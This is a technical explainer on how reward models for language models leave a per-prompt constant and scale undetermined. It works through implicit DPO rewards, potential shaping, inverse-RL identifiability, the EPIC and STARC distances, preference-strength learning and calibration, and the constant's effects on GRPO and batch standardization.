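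The theorem also does not guarantee that a trained policy's implicit reward grades new responses as well as a separate reward model does. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compares the two in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and finds that the implicit reward consistently does worse.

### Four choices of zero

A normalization can subtract any number from a prompt's scores, as long as that number rises by c whenever all the scores rise by c. The mean score, the score of one chosen response, the highest score and β · log Z(x) all have this property. Subtracting the difference between two scores wouldn't work, because that difference stays the same when both scores rise by c. For rules that set a weighted sum of the scores to zero, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the general condition that the weights must not sum to zero.

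The next table applies four normalizations to the responses that score 1 and 0, again with β = 1. In the last column, the reference policy gives the first response a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

| Normalization | What a score of zero means | Even reference policy | Reference policy of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z(x) = 1 (implicit reward) | The best policy gives the response the same probability as the reference policy | 0.380, −0.620 | 0.065, −0.935 |
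| Mean of the two scores is zero | As good as the average of the two | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Second response is zero | As good as the second response | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Best response is zero | No response is better | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |

The implicit rewards change with the reference policy, even though r is the same in both columns. If the reference policy already produces a response 90% of the time, the response's implicit reward can't exceed log(1/0.9) = 0.105, however good it is, because its probability can't exceed 1. If the reference policy produced the same response only 10% of the time, its implicit reward would be 0.841 with the same r. The implicit reward measures how much more or less likely a response has become relative to the reference policy, not how good it is. If all the responses to one prompt are equally excellent and all the responses to another are equally useless, the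 best policy keeps the reference policy's probabilities for both prompts, and every implicit reward is zero.

People who use a trained policy as a reward model sometimes lack the reference model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to treat π_ref as 1 and use the policy's probability alone. This changes the score by β · log π_ref(y|x), which depends on the response and so isn't a prompt constant. The change can reverse the order of two responses. In one example, the reference policy gives the better response a probability of 0.1, and the best policy raises it only to 0.232. The worse response has the remaining 0.768, so it scores higher when only the policy's probability is used.

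The position of the implicit reward's zero also depends on β. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their original scores are 1 and 0, the zero falls at an original score of β · log Z, which is 0.512 at β = 10, 0.620 at β = 1 and 0.931 at β = 0.1. As β falls and the penalty gets lighter, the zero moves from near the reference policy's average score to near the best score.

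The other three zeros depend on which responses the developer has. A prompt has too many possible responses to average over, so developers take the mean of a sample, and sampling from a better policy lowers every score. With the reference policy of 0.9 and 0.1, for instance, the mean of a large sample would be 0.9, and the two responses would score 0.1 and −0.9. Setting the best response to zero has a similar weakness, since finding a better one lowers all the others. According to *Direct Preference Optimization*, some earlier systems set each prompt's mean to zero and others subtracted the score of a human-written answer. When that answer is the zero, a response scores above zero if the reward model scores it higher than the answer, so the same response would score higher against a careless answer than against an expert one.

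## What changes when a response unfolds over several steps?

So far, each response has received a single score. But a language model writes one token at a time, and an assistant booking a flight may search, ask about dates and then pay. If every step can earn a reward, there are many more ways to change the rewards without changing anyone's choices. Adding a prompt constant leaves choices unchanged, but adding a constant at every step usually changes them because responses differ in length.

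### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning describes such tasks with states and actions. A state s is the situation before a step. The policy takes an action a in that state, which leads to a next state s′. When a language model writes a response, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from an initial state onwards, and a fragment is any contiguous part of it.

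The return G of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with less weight on later ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later adds 0.81 to the return. For responses of limited length, γ can be 1, which makes the return a plain sum.

### Potential shaping

Agents learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end, so designers often add rewards along the way. A robot that has to find a door might get a bonus for every step towards it. But if steps away from the door aren't penalized, the robot can earn more reward by walking back and forth than by going through.

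Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. With γ = 1, the robot loses exactly as much by stepping back as it gained by stepping forward. Bonuses of this kind (potential shaping) never change which policies are optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other kind of bonus is sure to preserve the optimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment.

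The reason is that the bonuses cancel. Over an episode of n steps they add

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + … + γ^(n−1)[γΦ(sn) − Φ(s(n−1))] = γ^n Φ(sn) − Φ(s0)

to the return. Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The final state must have a potential of zero, so the return changes by −Φ(s0), whatever happened in between.

For example, take γ = 0.9 and an episode of three steps through states with potentials 2, 5, 3 and 0. The bonuses are 0.9 · 5 − 2 = 2.5, then 0.9 · 3 − 5 = −2.3, then −3. After discounting, they add up to 2.5 − 2.07 − 2.43 = −2. The discounted bonuses on any other route from the same initial state to the end would also add up to −2. If final states could have different potentials, the total would be higher for some endings than for others.

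The same cancellation happens from any later state. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between their values don't change.

If the initial state is a prompt x, potential shaping changes the return of every response to x by −Φ(x), which is a prompt constant. Shaping can also produce any prompt constant c(x). If Φ(x) = −c(x) and all other states have zero potential, the first token earns an extra c(x) and later tokens earn nothing extra. Potential shaping and adding a prompt constant therefore have the same effect on returns measured from the start of the response.

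Shaping can also move rewards between tokens without changing any total. Suppose two three-token responses share their first two tokens and have total rewards of 1 and 0. One reward function gives the tokens 0, 0 and 1 in the first response and 0, 0 and 0 in the second. Another gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the first and 0.4, 0.3 and −0.7 in the second. Both functions give the same totals, so we can't learn from comparisons of complete responses whether the two shared tokens deserve any credit. A reward model trained on these comparisons may happen to give plausible scores to unfinished responses, but the comparisons don't determine those scores.

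### What each kind of comparison determines

As with single scores, data are good enough for a given use if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result. Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions fit the data under several ways of comparing trajectories.

If labellers can compare any two fragments, whatever their lengths, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to returns, the choice probabilities determine the exact reward for every step that can occur. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero. Labellers therefore prefer the step with probability σ(R(s, a, s′)), so a probability of 0.731 implies a reward of 1. This depends on labellers being able to say whether a step is better than nothing, and on "nothing" being worth zero to them. If they only compare fragments of equal length, adding a constant to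 the reward for every step changes both returns equally, so their choices don't determine that constant.

Comparisons of complete trajectories determine less about the reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons cannot distinguish a reward function from one altered by potential shaping, provided that all initial states have the same potential k. Every return can therefore shift, but only by the same amount, −k. This is because comparing every other trajectory with one reference trajectory gives every return relative to the reference, leaving only the reference's own return unknown.

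That theorem allows labellers to compare trajectories with different initial states. For a language model, this would mean comparing responses to different prompts. If labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt needs its own reference response, which again leaves one free constant per prompt. In terms of shaping, the initial states can then have different potentials.

If the labellers make no errors, the data contain only the correct order of the returns. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves this order unchanged. Skalse and colleagues present this as a lower bound on the ambiguity and note that further changes preserve the order in at least some environments. For example, any strictly increasing transformation of the total scores of a language model's responses to one prompt preserves their order.

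When actions have uncertain results, a ranking of the outcomes isn't enough to determine which action is best. Suppose an assistant can give a safe answer worth 1 or try something that is equally likely to end at 2 or at −1. The risky option averages 0.5, so the safe answer is better. Changing the scores from 2, 1 and −1 to 100, 3 and 2.9 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the risky option is now better, averaging 51.45 against 3 for the safe answer.

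Preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles over trajectories, remove this problem. Suppose someone who cares about the average return is offered either a response worth 1 for certain or a gamble that gives a response worth 2 with probability p and a response worth −1 otherwise. They are indifferent when 2p − (1 − p) = 1, or p = 2/3. If the best, middle and worst responses were instead worth 100, 3 and 2.9, they would be indifferent at p of about 0.001. The point of indifference therefore determines the ratio between the gaps, even though this person never makes a mistake. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such preferences determine the returns up to one positive scale factor and one additive constant. If every gamble involves only responses to a single prompt, each prompt has its own scale factor and constant.

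The table lists what remains undetermined in a response's total score. The middle column follows the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, and the last column applies the same reasoning to one prompt at a time.

| What labellers compare | Free when prompts may differ | Free when both options share a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of any length, logistic noise | Nothing | Nothing |
| Complete responses, logistic noise | One constant | One constant per prompt |
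| Complete responses, no errors | At least one constant and one scale factor | Any increasing transformation per prompt |
| Lotteries over complete responses | One constant and one scale factor | One constant and one scale factor per prompt |

These results assume unlimited data. If 73 of 100 labellers prefer one response, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.6 to 1.5, and most pairs in real datasets get far fewer judgments.

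The results also assume that people choose as the model describes. Suppose one conversation has turns worth 3, 3 and −2, and another has turns worth 1, 1 and 1. The returns are 4 and 3, but a labeller who judges a conversation by its worst turn will prefer the second. More data from this labeller would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward function. Skalse and colleagues expect the assumptions about behavior to fail to some degree in practice and leave the consequences for later work.

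### A constant for every token

Adding the same constant to every response's total reward preserves their ranking, but adding a constant to every token's reward can change it, because longer responses gain more. Suppose one response has a total reward of 1.0 over 10 tokens and another has 0.8 over 20 tokens. A bonus of 0.05 per token adds 0.5 to the first and 1.0 to the second, so the totals become 1.5 and 1.8 and the longer response ranks first. Any bonus above 0.02 per token reverses the order.

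The predicted probability that a labeller prefers the shorter response also changes, falling from σ(0.2) = 0.550 to σ(−0.3) = 0.426. Comparisons between responses of different lengths can therefore detect a constant added to each token's reward, but not a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Potential shaping can also add 0.05 per token, but it subtracts the accumulated bonus at the end. Let γ = 1 and let the potential be 0.05 times the number of tokens written so far, falling to zero when the response ends. In the 10-token response, the first nine tokens each receive an extra 0.05 and the last one loses 0.45. In the 20-token response, the first 19 tokens each receive the bonus and the last one loses 0.95. The total reward for each response is therefore unchanged.

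Skalse and colleagues point out that adding a constant reward at every step counts as shaping in a discounted task that never ends. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.05 at every step adds 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 to every return, since every trajectory has infinitely many steps. In tasks that can end, a bonus for each step encourages the agent to keep going, and a penalty encourages it to stop.

### Learning rewards from behavior

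People's actions reveal their preferences, as their comparisons do, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from those actions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out how much of the reward function can be recovered when an agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for randomness in its choices. The bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty relative to a reference policy that gives every action equal probability.

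Even someone who knows the agent's policy π exactly can't recover the reward. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

f(s, a) = λ · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the next state)

makes π the best policy, and v(s) is then the best attainable value from state s. Counting shows why the policy can't settle the matter. With 5 states and 3 actions in each, there are 15 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 10 independent numbers and leaves 5 free, one for each state. If the episode ends after a single response, the last term is zero and the formula becomes λ · log π(y|x) + v(x). The free number v(x) is the prompt constant.

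This ambiguity is harmless while the agent stays in the same environment, but it can matter in a different one. Suppose a support agent offers a refund, after which half the customers stay and half leave. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 4 if the customer stays and −2 if the customer leaves. Both average 1, so they lead to the same policy. In a shop where 90% of customers stay after a refund, the averages are 1 and 3.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state, an observed policy is compatible with any average reward for an action whose transition probabilities have changed. Comparisons of trajectories avoid this particular problem if both outcomes occur in the data, because labellers then judge staying and leaving separately.

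Skalse and colleagues show that combining two data sources narrows down the reward function more than either does alone, unless one already contains all the information in the other. In a fixed environment, most of the sources they study leave similar ambiguities about the reward, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

Cao and colleagues show how this can work. An agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the state it leads to, and its choices in one environment don't separate the two motives. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0 cares only about the immediate reward, and the logarithm of its odds of choosing action a over action b is 1. The immediate reward for a is then 1 point higher than for b. A second agent has the same reward function but γ = 0.9, and its log odds are 2.8. The other 1.8 points must come from the discounted values of the next states.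 Comparing the two agents' choices therefore shows that, for the second agent, the state after a is worth 1.8 / 0.9 = 2 points more than the state after b.

Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same reward function identify it up to a single constant if their discount rates or environments differ in a suitable way. A later test, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reports that varying the discount rate in a simulated grid of 100 states recovered the true reward up to a constant shift. Without the bonus for random choices, the reward's scale is also undetermined. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), show that a learner who can place the agent in any environment needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

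However, Cao and colleagues warn that this method can turn small errors in the estimated policies into large errors in the reward if the equations from the two agents are nearly redundant. The observer also has to know the discount rates. In a toy problem with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) finds that every guess at the two rates yields a reward function that explains the behavior and is unique up to a constant. About 40% of those functions generalized poorly to new tasks, so a reward function can be unique for the assumed rates and still be wrong.

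For single responses, the method fails for a more basic reason. The discount rate makes no difference when nothing follows the response, and no response affects which prompt came before it. A prompt is a state that the agent leaves at once and can never visit again. Cao and colleagues consider such a state in a proof about tasks with a fixed number of steps. Adding a constant to all the rewards in that state doesn't affect any decision, so no amount of observed behavior can reveal the constant.

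In the experiments with several experts, the reward similarly stayed unidentified in a grid world with wind and in a financial model, where part of the state lies outside the agent's control. Conversations with several turns are more promising, since an answer can influence what the user asks next. An agent's choice between two answers may then reveal which follow-up question it prefers, but not how it values the opening prompt.

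### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

The same ambiguity complicates direct comparisons between two reward models. In the example with two prompts, the scores were 2 and 1 for prompt A and 0.5 and −1 for prompt B. Adding 4 to prompt B's scores changed them to 4.5 and 3. The two sets of scores predict identical preferences, but the correlation between them is −0.41, which on its own would suggest that the models disagree.

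*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such differences. EPIC first replaces each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all functions related by potential shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions and returns √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition.

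EPIC standardizes the reward for a step by subtracting the average reward available in the current state and adding the discounted average reward available in the next state, along with an overall constant. When the episode ends after one response, there is no reward in the next state, and the overall constant doesn't affect the correlation. Standardizing then amounts to centering, or subtracting each prompt's mean score. Both sets of scores in the example become 0.5 and −0.5 for A and 0.75 and −0.75 for B, so the correlation is now 1 and the distance is 0.

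STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which Skalse, Farnik and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a similar family of distances. Each is computed by replacing both reward functions with standard versions, dividing each version by its size, and measuring how far apart the results are. A small distance guarantees a limit on how much true reward a developer can lose by optimizing one function when the other is correct. For single responses, one natural standard version is the equivalent function with the smallest sum of squares, which is again the centered one. If size and distance are both Euclidean and all responses have equal weight, the EPIC distance is exactly half the STARC distance.

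A distance of zero means the two models agree about responses to the same prompt. They may still disagree about every decision across prompts, such as which two of the four responses to keep, because centering removes the information those decisions use.

Both methods also rescale the scores, but only once for the whole set of prompts, so doubling every score has no effect but changing the scale for a single prompt does. If we multiply the scores for A by 10 and leave B alone, the centered scores become 5, −5, 0.75 and −0.75. Each prompt's responses keep their order, but the correlation with the original centered scores drops to 0.67 and the EPIC distance rises from 0 to 0.41.

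## Does a gap of one point mean the same for every prompt?

Multiplying one prompt's scores by 10 changes the EPIC distance, but whether that matters depends on what a score gap measures. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the higher-scoring response. Those odds depend on how much better that response is and how reliably raters notice the difference. Two prompts can therefore have very different score gaps even if the difference in quality between their responses is the same.

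### How rater precision changes the gap

Suppose each of two prompts has one response that is truly 1 point better than the other. Raters compare answers to the first prompt, a short arithmetic question, with a precision of 2, and answers to the second, a request for a long essay, with a precision of 0.5. Precision multiplies the true gap, so the better response wins σ(2) = 88.1% of comparisons for the arithmetic question and σ(0.5) = 62.2% for the essay. A reward model fitted with the same noise level for every prompt matches these rates with gaps of 2 and 0.5. Because the true gap is 1, these are also the two values of the prompt scale a(x).

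Best-of-n picks the same responses either way. Training with a KL penalty doesn't. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, the true scores would give the better response a probability of 0.731 for both prompts, while the fitted scores give it 0.881 and 0.622. The policy changes too much where judging is easy and too little where it is hard. (Some training methods divide each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, which removes the prompt scale along with any real differences in the size of the gaps.)

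The fitted gaps of 2 and 0.5 correctly predict what raters will choose. They are wrong only as measures of quality, and we can't detect that error from choices alone. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues found that annotators agreed slightly less about longer texts, with a median correlation of −0.07 between length and agreement. This could mean that long responses differ less in quality or that people make more mistakes when reading them.

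How a developer handles ties also affects the gap. Suppose 35 of 100 raters prefer the first response, 15 prefer the second and 50 call it a tie. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives 60 votes to 40, a gap of 0.405. Discarding the ties gives 35 to 15, a gap of 0.847. Kaufmann and colleagues discarded ties, which made up 26% of the judgments in the dataset they used.

### When raters want different things

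Precision describes raters who make mistakes about a shared standard, but raters may also have different standards. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A by 0.1 points and 40% prefer response B by 4 points. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 60% of the votes, and the fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4) = +0.405 in A's favor. But the average value of A minus that of B is 0.6 · 0.1 − 0.4 · 4 = −1.54, so B is better on average. The fitted gap misses this because the votes show which response each rater prefers but not by how much.

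Mistakes happen to help in this example. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, those who barely prefer A choose it 52.5% of the time, and those who strongly prefer B choose A 1.8% of the time. A then wins 32.2% of the votes, for a gap of −0.74, which has the right sign but is about half the right size. The same people with the same preferences can produce a positive or a negative gap, depending on how often they make mistakes.

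The average of −1.54 requires assuming that a point means the same to both groups. A rater's choices don't establish this, and people can reasonably disagree about whether strong preferences should count for more. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) mentions an approach that trains several reward functions so that their combined predictions match how annotators split. This preserves information about disagreement that a single score hides, but the split doesn't show how strongly each side feels.

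### Unanimous choices

With one judgment per pair, every pair is unanimous, so its best-fitting gap is infinite, as shown earlier. The gap a developer gets in practice depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores.

Suppose gradient descent adjusts a single gap g, starting from zero. The slope of the loss has magnitude 1 − σ(g), so with very small steps, the gap after training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate) satisfies g + e^g = 1 + t. The gap is 2.18 at t = 10, 4.57 at t = 100 and 6.90 at t = 1,000, so the predicted win rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9% with no new data. If the developer instead adds a penalty of 0.05 · g² to the loss and trains to convergence, the gap settles at 1.63. With a tenth of that penalty, it settles at 3.36.

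A few unanimous votes also provide little information about the true gap. At the 95% confidence level, ten votes out of ten rule out gaps below about 1.05 but set no upper limit. One vote out of one rules out only gaps below −2.94, so the response that won could still be one that loses 19 comparisons in 20.

A neural network can do better than this because it has to give similar scores to similar responses. If raters prefer the more detailed answer in 7 out of 10 similar pairs, the network can't easily fit every choice with a huge gap, so it may learn to predict that preference with a probability of about 70%. However, Kaufmann and colleagues caution that preference strength learned this way can be weak and noisy.

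### Learning strength from response times and agreement

ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' method for ranking comparisons by preference strength, can use response times because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. But some people are faster than others overall, so the method divides comparisons into groups, such as those by a single annotator, and uses only the order of response times within each group. It then fits a Plackett–Luce model that ranks comparisons instead of responses, where each comparison's strength is the score gap in favor of the chosen response. An extra item with a fixed strength of 0 goes at the bottom of every ranking, which pushes the gaps to be positive.

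Suppose an annotator makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds, so ResponseRank ranks the faster choice first. If the reward model gives the fast choice a gap of 1.7 and the slow one a gap of 0.5, this ranking has a probability of 0.42. If the gaps are swapped, the probability is 0.17. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases because it ignores speed. ResponseRank's loss is identical to it when a group contains only one comparison.

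Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true scores. Each of 100 runs had 50 training pairs, and the simulated annotators worked at different speeds. They introduced the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) to measure how well a model had learned strength. It is the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps.

| Simulated choices | PDC, Bradley–Terry | PDC, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
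|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley–Terry noise | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Noisy accumulation of evidence | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry results with 61 to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times cut its PDC to between 0.23 and 0.27, so the times carried information about preference strength. A rival method that assumed an exact formula linking time to strength did well when all annotators worked at the same speed, but when their speeds varied, its PDC fell from 0.70 to 0.23 in the error-free case.

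A positive PDC is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a correct ordering is enough to produce one. If three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and −1 and a model scores them 3, 2 and 1, the correlation between the true gaps and the model's gaps is 0.87. The improvement over Bradley–Terry is more informative, though some of it may come from better ordering, because accuracy also rose.

The results on real text were mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgments for each of about 10,000 pairs, using one of the four as the label. They evaluated the models on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that mostly requires picking the correct response out of four. The Bradley–Terry model scored 52.6%. ResponseRank scored 47.2% with response times, about the same as with random rankings (47.7%). The recorded times included time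 spent on extra questions, which may have obscured the signal. ResponseRank scored 53.2% when it instead used annotators' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear", but the difference from Bradley–Terry could be due to chance.

Agreement among the four annotators worked best, scoring 55.6% and matching the Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement takes four judgments per pair, so using fewer pairs does not save labor. Using agreement as the target probability in the Bradley–Terry loss gained only about 0.5 points, which suggests that the ranking itself helps. Replacing half of the agreement values with shuffled ones made the method score below the baseline.

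In a third set of experiments, the researchers used the learned rewards to train simulated robots and a car merging onto a highway. With noise-free data, ResponseRank achieved a higher final reward in three of the four tasks, but they ran each task only five times and many of the differences were within the margin of error. They did not test whether the method improves a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which they leave to future work.

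ResponseRank doesn't remove the prompt constant. Kaufmann and colleagues say it identifies scores only up to a shift, as the Bradley–Terry model does. They warn that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

The rankings can add information about the prompt scale, because one group may contain comparisons from many prompts. This works only if the signal measures strength of preference rather than ease of judging. In the example with precisions of 2 and 0.5, four raters would unanimously choose the better response 60% of the time for the arithmetic question and 15% of the time for the essay. Ranking by agreement would usually put the arithmetic comparison first, although the true gaps are equal. Grouping comparisons by type of task would avoid this mistake, but then the rankings would not relate gaps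 for arithmetic to gaps for essays.

### Do the predicted win rates come true?

A gap could still give a trustworthy probability even if it measures quality poorly. A model is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Thies and colleagues tested this for reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the categories of RewardBench 2 that have one correct response out of four. They used the Plackett–Luce model to turn the four scores into each response's probability of being best. For example, scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 become 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. They sorted these probabilities into ten bins and compared the average probability in each bin with the share of responses that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average difference across the bins.

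Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the match was imperfect, so accuracy can't replace a calibration test. Calibration was most strongly linked to accuracy on safety and staying on topic, and least to accuracy on mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence may track quality less well in those last two categories because answers are either right or wrong, and a small slip ruins the whole response. Because this correlation compares whole models, it doesn't show that a given model's gaps are less reliable for mathematics.

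The formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four, whereas the Plackett–Luce model divides each score's exponential by the sum of the exponentials. Unless this is a slip in notation, the results depend on the prompt constant. For example, adding 4 to scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 would lower the first response's share from 50% to 30% but leave its Plackett–Luce probability at 53%.

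Bradley–Terry gaps predict votes, but the benchmark measures correctness. Suppose 73% of raters choose the correct answer in every pair. A reward model that matches the votes perfectly will score the correct answer 1 point higher in each pair, which corresponds to a win probability of 73%. Because it ranks 100% of the pairs correctly, it is underconfident by 27 percentage points when judged by correctness.

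Good calibration on average can also hide errors that cancel. If a gap of 1 means a 90% win rate for arithmetic and 56% for poetry, the average win rate in a test with equal numbers of both will be 73%, as predicted. Thies and colleagues make the same point with weather forecasts, where predictions of a 30% chance of rain look accurate if it rains on 20% of those days in one season and 40% in another. A tester would have to check calibration separately for each kind of prompt to find out whether a point means the same for all of them.

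Developers can also calibrate gaps after training. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions to real conversations, with scores from 1 to 4 instead of Bradley–Terry scores. They fitted a formula, σ(a · gap + b), to half of another benchmark, tested it on the other half, and report that confidence and accuracy rose together. The formula uses the same a and b for every prompt, so it can correct the overall scale but not differences between prompts.

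### Equally correct answers

Thies and colleagues excluded the Ties category of RewardBench 2 because its prompts have several correct answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which also excludes Ties, reports 1,865 cases in the full benchmark and 1,763 without the category, so Ties has only 102. Ties still counts for a sixth of the final score, because the benchmark averages its six categories equally.

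Suppose a prompt asks for a prime number below 10. The answers 2, 3, 5 and 7 are all correct, so a good reward model should score them about equally and well above 4 or 9. The Ties score combines two conditions. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the spread between the highest and lowest correct answers. If the primes score 3.0, 2.8, 2.5 and 2.4 and the incorrect answers score 1.0 and 0.2, both conditions hold, since the margin is at least 1.4 and the spread is 0.6. If the primes instead score 5.0, 3.5, 2.0 and 1.6, the order is still right, but the spread of 3.4 is too large to meet the second condition.

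The practical reason *RewardBench 2* gives for the second condition is that training should push harder towards correct answers than towards a favorite among them. If β = 1 and the reference policy gives all the answers equal probability, the best policy would choose the top prime over the bottom one 65% of the time with the first set of scores and 97% with the second. Kaufmann and colleagues found that ranking by agreement brought some of its largest gains in this category.

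Neither condition tests whether a point means the same for every prompt. Multiplying all the scores for the prime-number prompt by 10 would multiply both the margin and the spread by 10, so the scores would still meet both conditions.

### What a developer can conclude from a gap

If a reward model scores one response 1 point above another, the safest conclusion is that raters would choose the first response more often. Reading the gap as a 73% win rate requires a calibration test on similar prompts with similar raters. Reading it as strength of preference requires either assuming that raters share a standard and judge responses with equal precision across prompts, or measuring strength with a signal that doesn't depend on how easy the comparison is.

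Whether to read a gap as a win rate or as a strength of preference depends on the decision. A developer who sends the most uncertain pairs to a human expert needs win rates, while one who can improve the answer to only one of two prompts needs strengths, to tell which improvement is worth more. In the example with the arithmetic question and the essay, the two improvements are worth the same, but the fitted gap is four times as large for the arithmetic question, so a developer who compared gaps would choose to improve the arithmetic answer.

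## When can the prompt constant disturb training?

Adding a prompt constant doesn't change the best policy, but training approaches that policy through thousands of small updates, each estimated from a few sampled responses. On average, the constant has no effect on these updates, but several common ways of processing scores can change that.

### The constant cancels on average but adds noise

In the simplest training method, the policy gradient, the policy samples a response, and the update moves the network's parameters in the direction that makes this response more likely, multiplied by its score. Averaged over all responses to a prompt, the update is

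Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y r(x, y) · ∇π(y|x),

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the parameters. Adding c(x) to every score adds c(x) · Σ_y ∇π(y|x). The probabilities always sum to 1, so if some rise, others fall by the same total. Their slopes therefore sum to zero, and the extra term disappears.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the average update unchanged, but it changes the update from each sample. Suppose a prompt has two responses with scores 1 and 0, and one parameter, the log odds of the better response, sets the policy. At equal probabilities, the slope of log π is 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one. The update is the slope times the score, so it is 0.5 when the policy samples the better response and 0 when it samples the worse one, with an average of 0.25. Adding 10 to both scores changes these updates to 5.5 and −5. The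 average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation rises from 0.25 to 5.25, so estimating the average with the same precision takes 441 times as many samples.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the score, which gives the response's advantage. By the argument above, any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the average update unchanged. With a baseline of 10.5, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, and either sample gives an update of 0.25.

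Leave-one-out methods sample several responses to the same prompt and subtract from each score a baseline, the average of the other scores. Adding 10 to every score also adds 10 to every baseline, so the constant cancels in each update, not just on average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the response itself, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that subtracting the group mean gives the leave-one-out advantage times (G − 1)/G, where G is the size of the group. For scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, leave-one-out gives advantages of 1, −0.333, −0.333 and −0.333, while subtracting the group mean gives 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, a difference in scale that a change in the learning rate can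 offset.

### Standardizing scores over a mixed batch

Some implementations instead standardize over a whole batch of prompts, subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes normalizing advantages across the batch as typical in reinforcement learning. If the prompt constants have not been removed before standardization, they dominate the standardized values.

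Suppose a batch contains two responses to a cooking question, with scores 1 and 0, and two responses to a coding question, with scores 11 and 10. The batch mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 5.02.

| Treatment of the scores | Cooking question | Coding question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 11, 10 |
| Standardize over the batch | −0.90, −1.09 | 1.09, 0.90 |
| Center within each prompt | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
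| Leave-one-out | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Center, then standardize over the batch | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| GRPO | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

After batch standardization, training pushes both cooking responses down and both coding responses up, although each question has one better and one worse response. The push shared by a question's two responses averages out over many batches, so only the gap between their standardized scores matters. That gap is now 0.2. If the coding responses had also scored 1 and 0, the standard deviation would have been 0.5 and the gap 2, so the constant has made the useful signal ten times smaller.

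Shrinking the gaps can even change the policy that training aims for. If the developer applies the KL penalty separately, after standardizing, smaller gaps have the same effect as a larger β. If β = 1, the reference policy chooses each response equally often, and the divisor is held fixed, the best policy chooses the better response 88% of the time when the gap is 2, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.2. The theorem that equivalent reward functions share a best policy still applies to the standardized scores, but two reward functions that were equivalent before batch standardization are no longer equivalent after it.

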